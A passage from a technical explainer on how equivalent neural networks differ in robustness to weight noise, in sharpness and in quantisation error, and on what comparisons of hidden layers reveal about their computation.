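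Equivalent networks with equal sums of squared weights can still differ in their error under noise, as the two versions of the tent network do. At $x=2$, the neurons of the first version have activity 3, 2 and 1, and their squared readouts sum to 6, so the expected squared error is $0.0001\times(14+5\times6)=0.0044$. In the flipped version, all three neurons are inactive at $x=2$, and noise of this size almost never activates them, so the error is practically zero. At $x=-2$, the two errors are swapped. The flipped version is therefore the better choice when most inputs are expected to be positive.

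### Spare neurons and copies

A neuron with readout 0 has no effect unless its readout is noisy, in which case it adds $s^2h^2$ to the expected squared error of each output. For example, adding $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+3)$ with readout 0 to the $|x|$ network raises the error at $x=1$ from 0.0002 to 0.0018, because the added neuron has an activity of 4 there. The neuron would add less than a tenth of the original 0.0002 if it were scaled down by a factor of 10, and 0.16, about 800 times the original, if it were scaled up by the same factor.

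Such neurons can make a hidden layer resemble that of a network with a different function, but they also increase the error from noise. In the XOR example, the neuron that made the type 1 network resemble type 4 raises the sum of the RSM's diagonal from 28 to 244, which makes the error from readout noise 8.7 times as large. We can reduce this error by scaling all the hidden neurons down by the same factor and their readouts up, but noise in the incoming weights then matters more. At the best common scale for each network, the modified network still has about three times the error of the original.

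Duplication can help or harm. Suppose a neuron has incoming weight $w$ and readout $a$, and we replace it by $k$ copies with readouts $a/k$. At $x=1$ the error is

$$s^2\left(\frac{a^2}{k}+kw^2\right).$$

Copying a neuron averages out the noise in the incoming weights, so the $a^2$ term shrinks, but each copy adds another noisy readout. The sum in brackets is never below $2|aw|$, which a single balanced neuron achieves. For a balanced neuron with $a=w=1$, a second copy raises the error by a quarter, from 0.0002 to 0.00025. But for a neuron with $w=0.1$ and $a=10$, using 100 copies reduces the error from about 0.01 to 0.0002.

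Noise causes a larger error when copies cancel each other. If the first neuron of the $|x|$ network is replaced by two copies with readouts 5 and −4, the error at $x=1$ is 0.0043. The copies' outputs cancel only while their activities are equal, and independent noise makes those activities differ.

### The theorems for linear networks

In a linear network no neuron ever switches off, so the calculation is exact even for large noise. Let $X$ hold $P$ training inputs as columns, and let $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ be the noise variances in the two weight matrices. The proof by Braun and colleagues gives the expected loss as

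$$c+\frac{1}{2P}\Big[N_o\sigma_2^2\|W_1X\|_F^2+\sigma_1^2\|X\|_F^2\|W_2\|_F^2+N_hN_o\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2\|X\|_F^2\Big],$$

where $N_h$ is the number of hidden neurons. For their theorem they choose $\sigma_1^2$ proportional to $1/\|X\|_F^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ proportional to $1/N_o$, so that squared hidden activity and squared readouts count equally. The minimum-representation-norm networks, and no others, then have the smallest expected loss. Since their RSM is unique, the most robust linear networks must all have the same RSM, which depends only on the task.

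In the copying task, with training inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and noise with standard deviation 0.01 in every weight, the network whose matrices are both the identity has an expected loss of 0.0002. The network with entries 5, 2, 2 and 1 has an expected loss of 0.0034, 17 times as much, although input noise affected both networks equally.

The assumption about noise scales affects the size of the most robust RSM but not its pattern. With other scales, one term counts $r$ times as much as the other, and we can compensate by rescaling the whole hidden layer, which multiplies the RSM by $\sqrt r$. For instance, suppose all the weights are equally noisy, the squared training inputs sum to 400, and there are four outputs. Then $r=100$, and the most robust RSM is ten times as large as the theorem's.

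The last term in the brackets doesn't depend on the weights, so it doesn't affect comparisons between networks of equal width. But it grows with the number of hidden neurons. With noise of 0.01, the copying network would need about 20,000 hidden neurons before this term doubled its loss. With larger noise, the term matters in narrower networks, because it grows with the fourth power of the noise while the others grow with the square.

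The theorem identifies the single best RSM, but a nearly optimal network can have quite a different one. Suppose ten singular directions contribute equally to the loss from noise. Stretching the hidden activity along one of them by a factor $k$, and shrinking the readout to match, multiplies that direction's contribution by $(k^2+1/k^2)/2$. If we accept 10% more total loss, this contribution can double, so $k^2$ can reach 3.7. That direction then has nearly four times its former weight in the RSM. Mild pressure towards robustness would therefore favour an RSM that roughly follows the task, but would not fix its details.

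Braun and colleagues also treat input noise and parameter noise together, with whitened inputs and with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ proportional to $1/N_i$ and $1/N_o$, where $N_i$ is the number of inputs. If $\kappa$ is the constant of proportionality and the inputs have an average square of 1, their general formula becomes

$$c+\frac{\sigma_x^2}{2}\|W_2W_1\|_F^2+\frac{\kappa(1+\sigma_x^2)}{2}\big(\|W_1\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2\big)+\frac{\kappa^2(1+\sigma_x^2)N_h}{2}.$$

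Whitened training inputs span the input space, so the product $W_2W_1$ is the same for all solutions. The most robust solutions therefore have the smallest weights. According to their theorem, both minimum-norm families are optimal. This holds as printed if the squares of each input coordinate sum to 1 over the training set, rather than average to 1. Otherwise, the representations of the two families differ in overall scale, and only the minimum-weight-norm family is exactly optimal. The pattern of the RSM is the same in both cases.

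When the inputs are not whitened, Braun and colleagues say only that the most robust solutions depend on the input statistics. We can go a little further if we hold the function fixed. The terms that contain $W_1$ then add up to the average squared hidden activity on noisy inputs, so the most robust version is, up to an overall scale, the one with the smallest representation norm on those inputs. With little input noise, its RSM has the same pattern as the version with the smallest representation norm on noiseless inputs, and as the noise grows, the pattern approaches that of the version with the smallest weights.

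Theiss and colleagues use the same representation norm for networks with an activation function, but they derive no noise formula for these networks. In a ReLU network, a neuron's readout magnifies noise only on the inputs for which the neuron is active. The total error in the ReLU formula therefore weights each neuron's squared readout by the summed squared lengths of those inputs, while the representation norm weights all readouts equally.

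For the $|x|$ network on the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2, with equal noise in all weights, each neuron contributes $s^2(5w^2+5a^2)$ to the error. This is smallest when $w$ and $a$ both have size 1, as in the usual version of the network. The smallest representation norm requires an incoming weight of about 0.67 instead. Both neurons change by the same factor, so the RSM keeps its pattern, but in other networks it may not. If all inputs have the same length, and one neuron is active on 100 of them but another on only one, the best balance for robustness gives the first feature ten times more weight in the RSM, relative to the second, than the smallest representation norm does. Braun and colleagues' theorem is a good guide to ReLU networks in that large activity and large readouts both cause errors, but it doesn't determine the most robust RSM.

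### Three kinds of noise

So far, every parameter has had noise of the same size, however large or small the parameter itself. Noise could also be proportional to each parameter, as when every weight is off by about 1%. In a network with one output, the expected squared error is then

$$\rho^2\sum_{j\text{ active}}a_j^2\Big(h_j^2+\sum_i w_{ji}^2x_i^2+b_j^2\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is the relative size of the noise. Positive rescaling multiplies the bracket by $c^2$ and divides $a_j^2$ by $c^2$, so it has no effect. Neurons with readout 0 contribute nothing, because 1% of zero is zero. Replacing a neuron by $k$ equal copies divides its error by $k$, without any lower limit.

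In a third case, the weights are exact but each neuron's activity has independent noise with standard deviation $\tau$. The expected squared error is then $\tau^2\sum_j\|\mathbf a_j\|^2$, so we can make the network as robust as we like by scaling up its activity and shrinking its readouts to match. An optimal network exists only if we also penalize large activity. A penalty proportional to squared activity gives the representation norm again, in suitable units.

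The table compares the three kinds of noise for the $|x|$ network at $x=1$: 0.01 in each weight, 1% of each weight, and 0.01 in the activity of each neuron, including silent ones.

| Version | Equal noise in all weights | Noise proportional to each weight | Noise in the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| First neuron scaled up by 10 | 0.0100 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| First neuron scaled down by 10 | 0.0100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
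| Extra neuron ReLU(x + 3) with readout 0 | 0.0018 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| First neuron duplicated, readouts ½ and ½ | 0.00025 | 0.0001 | 0.00015 |
| First neuron duplicated, readouts 5 and −4 | 0.0043 | 0.0082 | 0.0042 |

Only the last version is much worse than the usual one under all three kinds of noise. For the others, the same change can be harmful, harmless or helpful, depending on the noise. Calling a network "more robust to parameter noise" therefore means little unless we specify how the noise scales with the weights.

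Braun and colleagues suggest that brains and artificial networks may develop similar representations because robustness to parameter noise selects them. Their theorem supports this for noise that doesn't depend on the size of a weight. If noise were proportional to the weights, a network could add large neurons with readout 0 and approximate almost any RSM without becoming less robust. They also mention spontaneous neural activity as a source of noise in the brain, but the theorem doesn't cover it, and this noise alone would favour ever larger activity. The argument therefore needs evidence about how synapses fluctuate.

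### Sharpness

Machine-learning researchers had met the same problem earlier, while debating why trained networks generalise, or work well on new data. A network is at a sharp minimum if small changes to its parameters raise the loss a lot, and at a flat one if they don't. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, trace the idea that flat minima generalise better to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997, and say that Keskar and colleagues had recently revived it.

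Sharpness is closely related to parameter noise. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, and its trace is the sum of the entries on its diagonal. For small noise at a minimum, the expected rise in the loss is $\tfrac12s^2$ times the trace. Take the first neuron of the $|x|$ network, with incoming weight $w$ and readout $a$, and let the loss be $\tfrac12(aw-1)^2$, half the squared error at $x=1$. Scaling the neuron up by 10 changes the Hessian from

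$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{to}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0.01&1\\1&100\end{pmatrix}.$$

The trace rises from 2 to 100.01, and half of it times $s^2$ gives half the squared errors of 0.0002 and 0.01 found above.

Dinh and colleagues use this change to prove that, for any minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network where the Hessian is nonzero, there are equivalent networks whose Hessians have a largest eigenvalue as large as one likes. Equivalent networks make the same predictions on all new data, so a sharp minimum can generalise just as well as a flat one. This kind of sharpness therefore can't by itself explain generalisation.

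Measuring flatness by the size of the surrounding region doesn't help, because all minima come out equally flat. Dinh and colleagues consider the whole connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays below some slightly higher value, and prove that its volume is always infinite. In the one-neuron example, the region is a strip around the curve $aw=1$. The strip gets narrower as $w$ grows, but the part between $w=1$ and $w=10$ has the same area as the part between 10 and 100, and as each tenfold range after that, so the total area is infinite.

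Rescaling also affects optimisation. It divides the gradient of the incoming weights by some factor and multiplies the gradient of the readouts by the same factor. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) points out that a badly conditioned minimum, where the curvature is much larger in some directions than in others, can have better-conditioned equivalents. However, rescaling can't fix every case of bad conditioning.

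One reply to Dinh and colleagues is to measure sharpness in a way that rescaling doesn't affect. In *ASAM* (2021), Kwon and colleagues attribute the weak correlation between sharpness and generalisation to sharpness's dependence on scale. Their adaptive sharpness divides the change in each parameter by the parameter's size, then measures the largest increase in loss within a fixed radius $\rho$. In the one-neuron example, this increase is about $\rho^2$ whether or not the neuron is scaled up, so a radius of 0.01 gives about 0.0001 for both versions. By contrast, an ordinary change of length 0.01 raises the loss by at most 0.0001 in the usual version and 0.005 in the scaled one.

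Shrinking the weights just before batch normalisation doesn't change the network's function, but it makes the function more sensitive to noise of a fixed size. A change of length 0.01 is small for a weight vector of length 1, but it can reverse the direction of one of length 0.005. *BN-invariant sharpness regularizes the training model to better generalization* (2021) notes that ordinary sharpness grows without limit as such weights approach zero, and proposes a measure that accounts for their scale. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) lists other measures that don't depend on the parametrisation, including one by Liang and colleagues based on the Fisher–Rao metric, which measures a change in parameters by its effect on the network's predictions.

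*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats scale invariance as desirable but not required, and notes that removing the effect of scale still leaves other function-preserving changes. Duplicating a neuron is one such change. Replacing the neuron above with $k$ equal copies lowers its adaptive sharpness from $\rho^2$ to $\rho^2/k$, while using two copies with readouts 1,000 and −999 raises it about two million times. So adaptive sharpness can also take very different values for networks that generalise identically.

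I think these replies are right about generalisation but don't show that ordinary sharpness is meaningless. Equivalent networks generalise equally well, so a measure meant to explain generalisation should have the same value for all of them. But predicting which of them will survive damaged weights requires a measure that can differ between them. Ordinary sharpness can be used to predict this for noise of equal size in all weights, and adaptive sharpness can be used to predict it, in the worst case, for noise proportional to each weight. A measure that stayed the same under every function-preserving change would depend only on the function, so it couldn't be used to predict which equivalent network would better survive any kind of noise.

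*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) cites the construction by Dinh and colleagues as a close precedent for the problem that a measurement of a hidden layer can change even when the network's function hasn't.

### Noise during training as a penalty

If noise is present while a network learns, training minimises the expected loss under noise, and the formulas above become penalties. Bishop showed in 1995 that training with a small amount of input noise is approximately the same as adding a penalty on the function's slopes. For one output and the squared error, averaging over noise of variance $s^2$ in each input gives

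$$(f-y)^2+s^2\|\nabla f\|^2+s^2(f-y)\nabla^2f,$$

where $y$ is the correct output, $\nabla f$ holds the slopes of $f$ and $\nabla^2f$ is the sum of its second derivatives. The last term averages to zero if the network outputs the average correct answer for each input, which leaves the penalty on the slopes. In a linear network, the slopes are the entries of $W_2W_1$, and the penalty is the one in Braun and colleagues' result on input noise.

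Equivalent networks have the same slopes, so this penalty can make training prefer one function over another but never one equivalent version over another. Parameter noise during training can do both. For the neuron with incoming weight $w$ and readout $a$, averaging over fresh noise in both weights gives exactly

$$\tfrac12(aw-1)^2+\tfrac{s^2}{2}(a^2+w^2)+\tfrac{s^4}{2}.$$

This is weight decay with $\lambda=s^2$, plus a constant. Noise of 0.01 acts like a decay of 0.0001, which at a learning rate of 0.1 halves the imbalance between the two weights about every 35,000 steps, as calculated earlier. Noise of 0.1 would halve it about every 350 steps, but would also lower the product $aw$ from 1 to 0.99. With more inputs, the penalty applies to hidden activity and readouts instead of the weights, and in linear networks it favours the minimum-representation-norm version.

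When the noise in each weight is proportional to that weight, the penalty depends on $a$ and $w$ only through their product, so the imbalance does not change during gradient flow on the average loss. If a neuron has several copies, however, the penalty is smallest when they all contribute equally to the output.

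## Measuring robustness in trained and quantised networks

The noise formulas hold when the noise is small and switches no neuron on or off. Outside that range, we have to add noise to the trained network and count its errors. The most informative comparison is between a network and an equivalent version of it. Both compute the same function, so any difference in how they respond to parameter noise must come from their weights.

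### A test for equivalent networks

1. Build the second network by an exact rule, such as rescaling or duplicating neurons. In their linear simulations, Braun and colleagues also used a looser method. They pushed all the weights in random directions, trained the network until the error vanished again, and repeated this many times. Networks found this way need only agree on the training data.
2. Compare the outputs of the two networks on test inputs and also on random inputs. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, differences of about a millionth of the output's size are normal. Scaling neurons by a power of 2 avoids even these, since it changes only the exponent of each stored number. Many language models use a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits, so it is better to transform their weights in a more precise format first.
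3. Choose between noise of a fixed size and noise proportional to each weight, and decide whether the biases get it too.
4. Increase the noise in steps, from a level that changes almost nothing to one at which the network is guessing.
5. At each level, average over many random draws. For one output and one input, the squared error of a single draw typically varies by 1.4 times its own average, so an estimate within about 10% takes some 200 draws. More test inputs don't replace more draws, because one draw of weight noise affects all the inputs together.
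6. Repeat the test on networks trained from different random starting weights, and compare each altered network with the one it came from. If the alteration made no difference, it would look worse in all of eight such pairs only once in 256 times.
7. Plot the error against the noise level for both networks, along with the spread between repetitions.

The start of the curve can be used to check the code. While the noise is small, making it ten times larger should make the squared change in the output 100 times larger, and the size of that change should match the formula. Braun and colleagues compared theory and simulation this way for a linear network with 6 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and 2 outputs. They averaged the loss over 500,000 draws at every step of a random walk through equivalent weights. The minimum-representation-norm networks were the most robust to parameter noise, as the theorem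 predicts.

We need the whole curve of error against noise because equivalent networks agree at both ends. Without noise they make the same errors, and with enough noise any classifier of ten digits is wrong about 90% of the time. A test at a single noise level can easily fall near either end and miss the difference. Horizontal distances between curves, which compare the noise levels at which networks reach the same error, are often easier to interpret than vertical ones. For example, if we scale up every neuron of a balanced ReLU network tenfold, it should reach a given squared error at about a seventh of the original noise level.

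Scaling the noise to the size of each layer's weights is a more serious mistake, because the noise then changes with the weights and can hide the effect of rescaling them. Suppose we multiply the incoming weights of the $|x|$ network by 10 and divide its readouts by 10, so that the incoming weights are 10 and −10 and the readouts are both 0.1. Noise with a fixed standard deviation of 0.01 raises the expected squared error at $x=1$ from 0.0002 to 0.01. But if the noise is 1% of the typical weight in each layer, its standard deviation is 0.1 for the incoming weights and 0.001 for the readouts, and the error is 0.0002 again.

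This choice can also hide the effect of neurons with readout 0. If we double a layer's width by adding such neurons, the total size of the readout weights doesn't change. Noise set to a fixed share of that size is then spread over twice as many weights, so each weight gets half the variance. The total variance of the output error stays the same if the new neurons are about as active as the old ones. Layer-relative noise can be realistic, for instance on a chip that stretches every layer's weights over the same physical range, but it tests a different kind of robustness from noise of a fixed size.

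### Noise in a digit classifier

Braun and colleagues ran such a comparison on eight MNIST classifiers like the one whose hidden layer they reshaped. Each was a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons, trained from different small starting weights for 30 passes through the training images. They then altered each network in the four ways described earlier: rescaling every neuron by the same factor, adding neurons with readout 0, duplicating every neuron, and changing the incoming weights in directions that the training images don't use. Only the last of these can change the function, and only on inputs that use those directions. Without noise, none of the alterations raised the error on the test images, so classifying those images can't have depended much on the unused directions.

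| Alteration | Test error under input noise | Test error under parameter noise |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled neurons | Same as the original | Rises faster |
| Added neurons with readout 0 | Same as the original | Rises faster |
| Duplicated neurons | Same as the original | Rises faster, but least of the three |
| Changed unused directions | Rises faster | Same as the original |

The pattern agrees with the formulas, because pixel noise moves an image into the unused directions, where the fourth alteration has changed the function, but parameter noise does not move the image into them.

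The results also show that the noise didn't scale with the size of each layer or of each weight. If it had, the rescaled networks would have done exactly as well as the originals.

We can learn a little more from the duplicated networks. Duplication doubles the squared error caused by noisy readouts and halves the squared error caused by noisy incoming weights. If noisy readouts cause a share $f$ of the original error, the new error is

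$$2f+\tfrac12(1-f)=\tfrac12+\tfrac32f$$

times the original. This exceeds 1 only if $f$ is more than a third. So, as long as the noise is small and the test error follows the squared change in the outputs, noisy readouts must have caused more than a third of the trained networks' error.

Adding the same number of neurons with readout 0, if they are as active as the originals, would multiply the error by $1+f$. This is always more than duplication does, because the added neurons have noisy readouts but don't average anything out. In the formula, duplicating every neuron has the same effect as scaling every neuron up by $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, so a milder rescaling would have harmed the networks less than duplication did. I think the directions in the table are general, but the order among the three harmful alterations results from how strongly Braun and colleagues applied them.

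The experiment doesn't show that training found the most robust version of the network, because every alteration tested was of a kind likely to reduce robustness. A harder test would be to choose each neuron's scale to minimise the expected error, then check whether the resulting network is more robust than the trained one.

### Small and large starting weights

Separately trained networks can differ greatly in their robustness to input noise, even if all of them learn the task. Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, used images of a blurred blob in one of 25 positions. The network had to report a reward that depended on the blob's horizontal position in one context and on its vertical position in the other. It had 25 pixel inputs, two context inputs, 100 hidden ReLU neurons and one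 output.

Flesch and colleagues varied the size of the starting weights in the first layer from 0.01 to 3 and trained 30 networks at each size. Networks that started with large weights learned up to ten times faster. Their incoming weights changed little, and the hidden layer mostly kept the arrangement of the inputs, including the position that didn't matter in the current context. Networks that started with small weights largely suppressed the irrelevant position.

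After training, Flesch and colleagues added random noise to the inputs at ten strengths from 0 to 0.1. The networks with small starting weights stayed more accurate, and a paired comparison over the 30 runs gave $t=14.55$, which means that the advantage was very consistent. (A $t$ value doesn't tell us how large it was.)

Equivalent networks respond identically to input noise, whatever their hidden layers look like, so the tidier hidden layer doesn't itself explain the robustness. The two groups must have learned different functions, which was possible because they only had to agree on 50 combinations of position and context. Most likely, as in the fourth alteration in the MNIST experiment, large starting weights remain in input directions that the blurred images hardly use, and noise in the pixels reaches those directions. Flesch and colleagues didn't test this explanation or add noise to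 the weights.

Another of their tests acts on the hidden layer. They kept only the leading principal components of the hidden activity and checked whether the network still worked. With small starting weights, six components held 95% of the variance and three were enough for full accuracy. With large starting weights, nine components held 95% of the variance and eight were needed for full accuracy. Equivalent networks can give different results in this test, because rescaling a neuron changes which components lead. A component with high variance also may not affect the output. In the usual $|x|$ network, the first component holds 91% of the variance on the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2, but the output depends entirely on the second.

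### Why rounding error depends on the largest value

Engineers deliberately disturb a language model's weights when they quantise it, which means storing the weights in fewer bits. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits.

In the simplest scheme, a group of weights shares one step size, and we round every weight to a whole number of steps. With $b$ bits the step is

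$$\Delta=\frac{\text{largest absolute value in the group}}{2^{b-1}-1},$$

which for 4 bits is a seventh of the largest value. No error exceeds half a step, and the average squared error is about $\Delta^2/12$ if the values spread over many steps. A single large value therefore makes the rounding coarser for its whole group.

Equivalent networks can behave very differently after this kind of rounding. The table shows three versions of the $|x|$ network, rounded to 4 bits with one step size for the incoming weights and another for the readouts.

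| Version | Incoming weights after rounding | Readouts after rounding | Output at 1 and at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1 and −1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| First neuron scaled up by 10 | 10 and −1.43 | 0.14 and 1 | 1.43 and 1.43 |
| First neuron scaled up by 100 | 100 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

In the last row, rounding sets the first neuron's readout weight and the second neuron's incoming weight to 0, so the network outputs 0 for every input. All three networks computed $|x|$ exactly before rounding.

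Undoing the scaling before rounding fixes this. Cross-layer equalisation, a method from 2019, rescales each ReLU neuron until its largest incoming weight and largest outgoing weight are equal in size. In the example, this restores the usual version in both cases. The method uses the same balance condition as for small weights, but compares the largest entry of each weight vector instead of its length.

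Many systems also round activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. In large language models, a few channels (coordinates of the activations) take values far above the rest. SmoothQuant (2022) divides such a channel by a factor and multiplies the weights applied to it by the same factor. If one channel reaches 80 while the others stay below 1, dividing it by 8 reduces the 4-bit rounding step from 11.4 to 1.4, but a weight of 0.1 applied to that channel becomes 0.8. *ConQuR* (2026) describes this as moving the difficulty from the activations into the weights. According to *ReSpinQuant* (2026), scaling channels individually often fails to suppress the outliers fully at fewer than 4 bits.

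### Rotating before rounding

Rotations spread a large value over many coordinates. Take the activations (7, 0.4, −0.3, 0.2). At 4 bits the step is 1, and rounding gives (7, 0, 0, 0), so the three small numbers disappear. Now multiply the vector first by the matrix

$$R=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The result is (3.65, 3.05, 3.75, 3.55). Its largest entry is 3.75, so the step is only 0.54. Rounding this vector and then rotating it back gives about (7.23, 0.27, −0.27, 0.27). The small numbers return with the correct signs, and the total squared error falls from 0.29 to 0.08.

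$R$ is a Hadamard matrix divided by the square root of its width, and its entries all have the same magnitude. In a layer with 4,096 channels, it reduces an isolated outlier by a factor of 64. A fast algorithm applies $R$ with about 49,000 additions and subtractions, whereas an arbitrary matrix of this size would take 16.8 million multiplications.

ConQuR credits QuIP with introducing random rotations to make a language model's weights easier to round. QuaRot (2024) applied fixed Hadamard rotations throughout the network so that weights, activations and the key-value cache (keys and values stored from earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them) could all use 4 bits. SpinQuant (2024) optimises the rotation. ReSpinQuant explains that SpinQuant uses one rotation for the entire residual stream, so engineers can build it into the weights in advance, adding no computation while the model runs.

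*SignRot* (2026) points out that a rotation cannot be merged into the preceding weights if a nonlinear activation function lies in between, as it does before the last matrix of a feedforward layer. The model has to apply that rotation every time it runs. The rotation therefore changes the numbers that the model then rounds, but not the features of the feedforward neurons. In the residual stream, by contrast, the rotation changes what every coordinate represents.

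### Newer methods

A fixed rotation can increase the largest value. For example, the matrix $R$ turns (7, 7, 7, 7) into (14, 0, 0, 0). If we first flip the sign of the last entry, the rotation gives (7, 7, 7, −7), and the largest magnitude stays at 7. SignRot handles very large outliers by adjusting the signs in a Hadamard rotation. It gives an example from the second layer of LLaMA2-7B in which outliers remain after a rotation with random signs. SignRot doesn't train the rotation, and it quantises a model with 7 billion parameters in about 3 minutes with plain rounding, or about 15 with GPTQ, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for errors in those already rounded.

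*OffQ* (2026) first gathers the outliers into a few channels, then uses a Hadamard rotation to turn them into an offset that a whole group shares. For example, the outlier contributes 3.5 to every entry of the vector (3.65, 3.05, 3.75, 3.55). Storing 3.5 separately leaves (0.15, −0.45, 0.25, 0.05), which reduces the step from 0.54 to 0.06. OffQ reports significantly better accuracy than earlier methods with 4-bit weights, activations and cache, across several language model architectures.

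*OptRot* (Gadhikar, Grazzi and Hensman, 2025) chooses a rotation by minimising the sum of the fourth powers of the weights. The sum of squares wouldn't work, since rotations don't change it. In the example above, it stays at 49.29, while the sum of fourth powers drops from 2,401 to 621. For rounding weights, this rule outperformed both Hadamard rotations and SpinQuant, although SpinQuant needs data and more computation. It also helped with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, but it performed worse when the activations had only 4 bits too. Gadhikar and colleagues take this as a sign of a trade-off between rounding weights well and rounding activations well. As with random noise, which equivalent network is best depends on which numbers are disturbed.

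*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) reproduces measurements by Hooper and colleagues of how rounding only the key-value cache affected the first LLaMA-7B. That model dates from 2023, so the exact figures may not carry over to current models. The measurements are in perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Without rounding, the perplexity was 5.68, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.68 equally likely tokens.

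| Bits in the cache | KVQuant, with 1% of values at full precision |
|---|---|
| 4 | 5.69 |
| 3 | 5.75 |
| 2 | 6.01 |

Rounding to 4 bits with a single step size for each token raises perplexity by 0.30, and at 2 bits the model breaks down. KVQuant, the method in the table, groups the keys by channel before the rotary position embedding mixes the channels, so a channel with large values doesn't worsen the rounding of the others. It also uses uneven steps and keeps the first token and the most extreme 1% of values at full precision. These figures are good evidence that large values cause most of the damage, but they don't test rotations, because KVQuant works mainly by choosing better groups and exceptions.

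### How rounding differs from random noise

Rounding the same weights to the nearest step gives the same errors every time, so repeating the test gives no new results to average. A tester can instead vary the number of bits, how the weights are grouped, the trained network, and the data that some methods use to choose their step sizes. The errors also depend on the weights, since a weight of exactly 0 stays 0 and any weight smaller in magnitude than half a step becomes 0.

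As a result, equivalent networks don't rank in the same order under rounding as under noise of a fixed size. Suppose we round the weights of the altered MNIST networks, using one step size per layer, and leave the biases and activations unrounded.

| Alteration | Effect of parameter noise, as measured | Effect of rounding the weights, by calculation |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons rescaled by the same factor | Harmful | None, because the step size scales with the weights |
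| Added neurons with readout 0 | Harmful | None, unless they contain the largest incoming weight |
| Duplicated neurons | Harmful | None, because both copies round to the same values |
| Changed unused directions | None | Harmful if it raises the largest incoming weight |

Duplicating a neuron shows most clearly how rounding differs from independent noise. The noise partly averages out over the two copies, but rounding changes both copies identically. Duplication halves both the readouts and their step size, so the two rounded copies together do exactly what the single rounded neuron would.

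Rotating the hidden layer of a linear network does not change the expected error caused by independent noise of equal size in every weight, because the rotation preserves the total squared activity and the total squared readouts. It can, however, change the rounding error severalfold, as the vector with the 7 shows. The rotation also leaves every entry of the RSM unchanged. An RSM can therefore provide some information about robustness to random noise, but two layers with identical RSMs can respond very differently to rounding.

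### Features and robustness in larger networks

The MNIST classifier with 1,024 hidden neurons is useful because Braun and colleagues examined both the RSM and the robustness of versions with the same function. The other work covers only one or the other. Theiss and colleagues prove how much an RSM can change but add no noise to their networks. They mention robustness only in their discussion, where they suggest that rules such as preferring small weights could help distinguish meaningful differences between individuals from inconsequential ones. Flesch and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on pictures of trees and found the same contrast between small and large starting weights in the hidden layers, but their noise test used the network with 100 hidden neurons.

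Quantisation researchers work with models of billions of parameters and change them by exact rules before rounding. They mainly measure activation sizes and the model's performance afterwards, which doesn't show how the features relate to robustness. The rescaling that gated feedforward layers permit could test this directly, because it changes a layer's RSM and its rounding errors but not the model's function. One could rescale a model in many ways, record the RSM of each version, and compare the versions' perplexities after rounding and after adding random noise of a fixed size.

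## Judging what a hidden layer shows about the computation

Even if one network's hidden layer predicts another's almost perfectly, the two networks may not reach their answers in the same way. Researchers can test what hidden layers show about computation by comparing equivalent networks, because no difference between them can be due to the function. Braun and colleagues ran this test on linear networks, using three methods that neuroscientists rely on.

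### Regression, RSMs and decoders in linear networks

Braun and colleagues studied networks with 6 input, 16 hidden and 2 output neurons, whose task was to map 4 random inputs to random outputs. They moved the weights through one family of solutions at a time (least-squares, minimum-representation-norm or minimum-weight-norm). They then compared hidden layers between networks with the same function and between networks with different functions.

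In the regression test, scores were slightly higher on average when the two networks computed the same function, but the network family mattered much more. Among networks with different functions, the least-squares networks were the best predictors, although the task hardly constrains their hidden layers. Minimum-norm layers predicted least-squares layers poorly even when the function was the same.

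The number of dimensions each layer's activity fills explains this. The four hidden vectors of a least-squares network are generally linearly independent, so a weighted sum of its neurons can produce any four values. Plain regression can therefore reproduce any other layer on those inputs, whatever the other network computes. Braun and colleagues penalised large coefficients, which lowers the scores a little. The activity of a minimum-norm layer fills only two dimensions, one for each output, so it can't reproduce a layer that fills four. Testing the regression on new inputs wouldn't remove the problem, because 16 neurons can preserve all six input features, and every other linear layer is a weighted sum of those features. A high score may only mean that the predicting layer has kept most of its input.

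The RSM comparison used distances between hidden vectors. For least-squares networks, the correlations varied unpredictably during the walk, whether or not the functions were the same. For minimum-norm networks, they stayed constant but were not necessarily high. The two minimum-norm families have different RSMs, so they matched imperfectly even when they computed the same function. Four inputs give only six distances, which makes large swings easier, but the freedom to change the hidden vectors doesn't depend on having so few inputs.

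Braun and colleagues also fitted a linear decoder to the hidden layer at the start of the walk and kept it fixed. Its error grew rapidly while the network's own output stayed the same. In the $|x|$ network, for example, the original readout weights, 1 and 1, correctly give 2 for the input 2, but if we scale the first neuron up by 10, the same decoder gives 20. A fixed decoder can fail even when every entry of the RSM stays the same. If we rotate the hidden layer of the network that copies two numbers by 90 degrees, the RSM doesn't change, but the input (1, 0) now produces the hidden vector (0, 1), and the old decoder outputs (0, 1).

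Recordings from several species show neural activity that drifts over weeks while behaviour stays stable. The simulation shows that such drift can happen without a change in function. It can't show that drift in brains is harmless in this way, because it updated both layers together, and in a brain something would have to adjust the readout in step with the activity.

Inferring that two networks compute the same function because their hidden layers match is the opposite error, and it is just as easy to make. Changing the second readout weight of the $|x|$ network from 1 to −1 makes the network compute $x$ without changing its hidden layer.

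### Variance is a poor guide to importance

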